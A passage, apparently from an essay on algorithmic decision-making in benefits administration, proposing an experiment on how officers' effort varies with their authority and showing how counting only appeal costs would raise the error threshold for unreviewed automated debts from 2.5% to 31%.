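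Applying Athey and colleagues' model would require evidence on how people's effort changes with their authority. To measure this, a benefits office could give officers the final decision on a randomly chosen half of similar cases and only an advisory role on the rest, then count how often they open the claimant's payslips in each half.

Someone also has to decide what an error costs, and to whom. In the first example, an error costs 1,000 and the threshold is 2.5%. If a department counted only the 50 it would spend handling an appeal, and ignored the harm to the person wrongly billed, the same formula would give a threshold of 31%. By that calculation, the software could issue debts with a 30% chance of being false without an officer looking at them.
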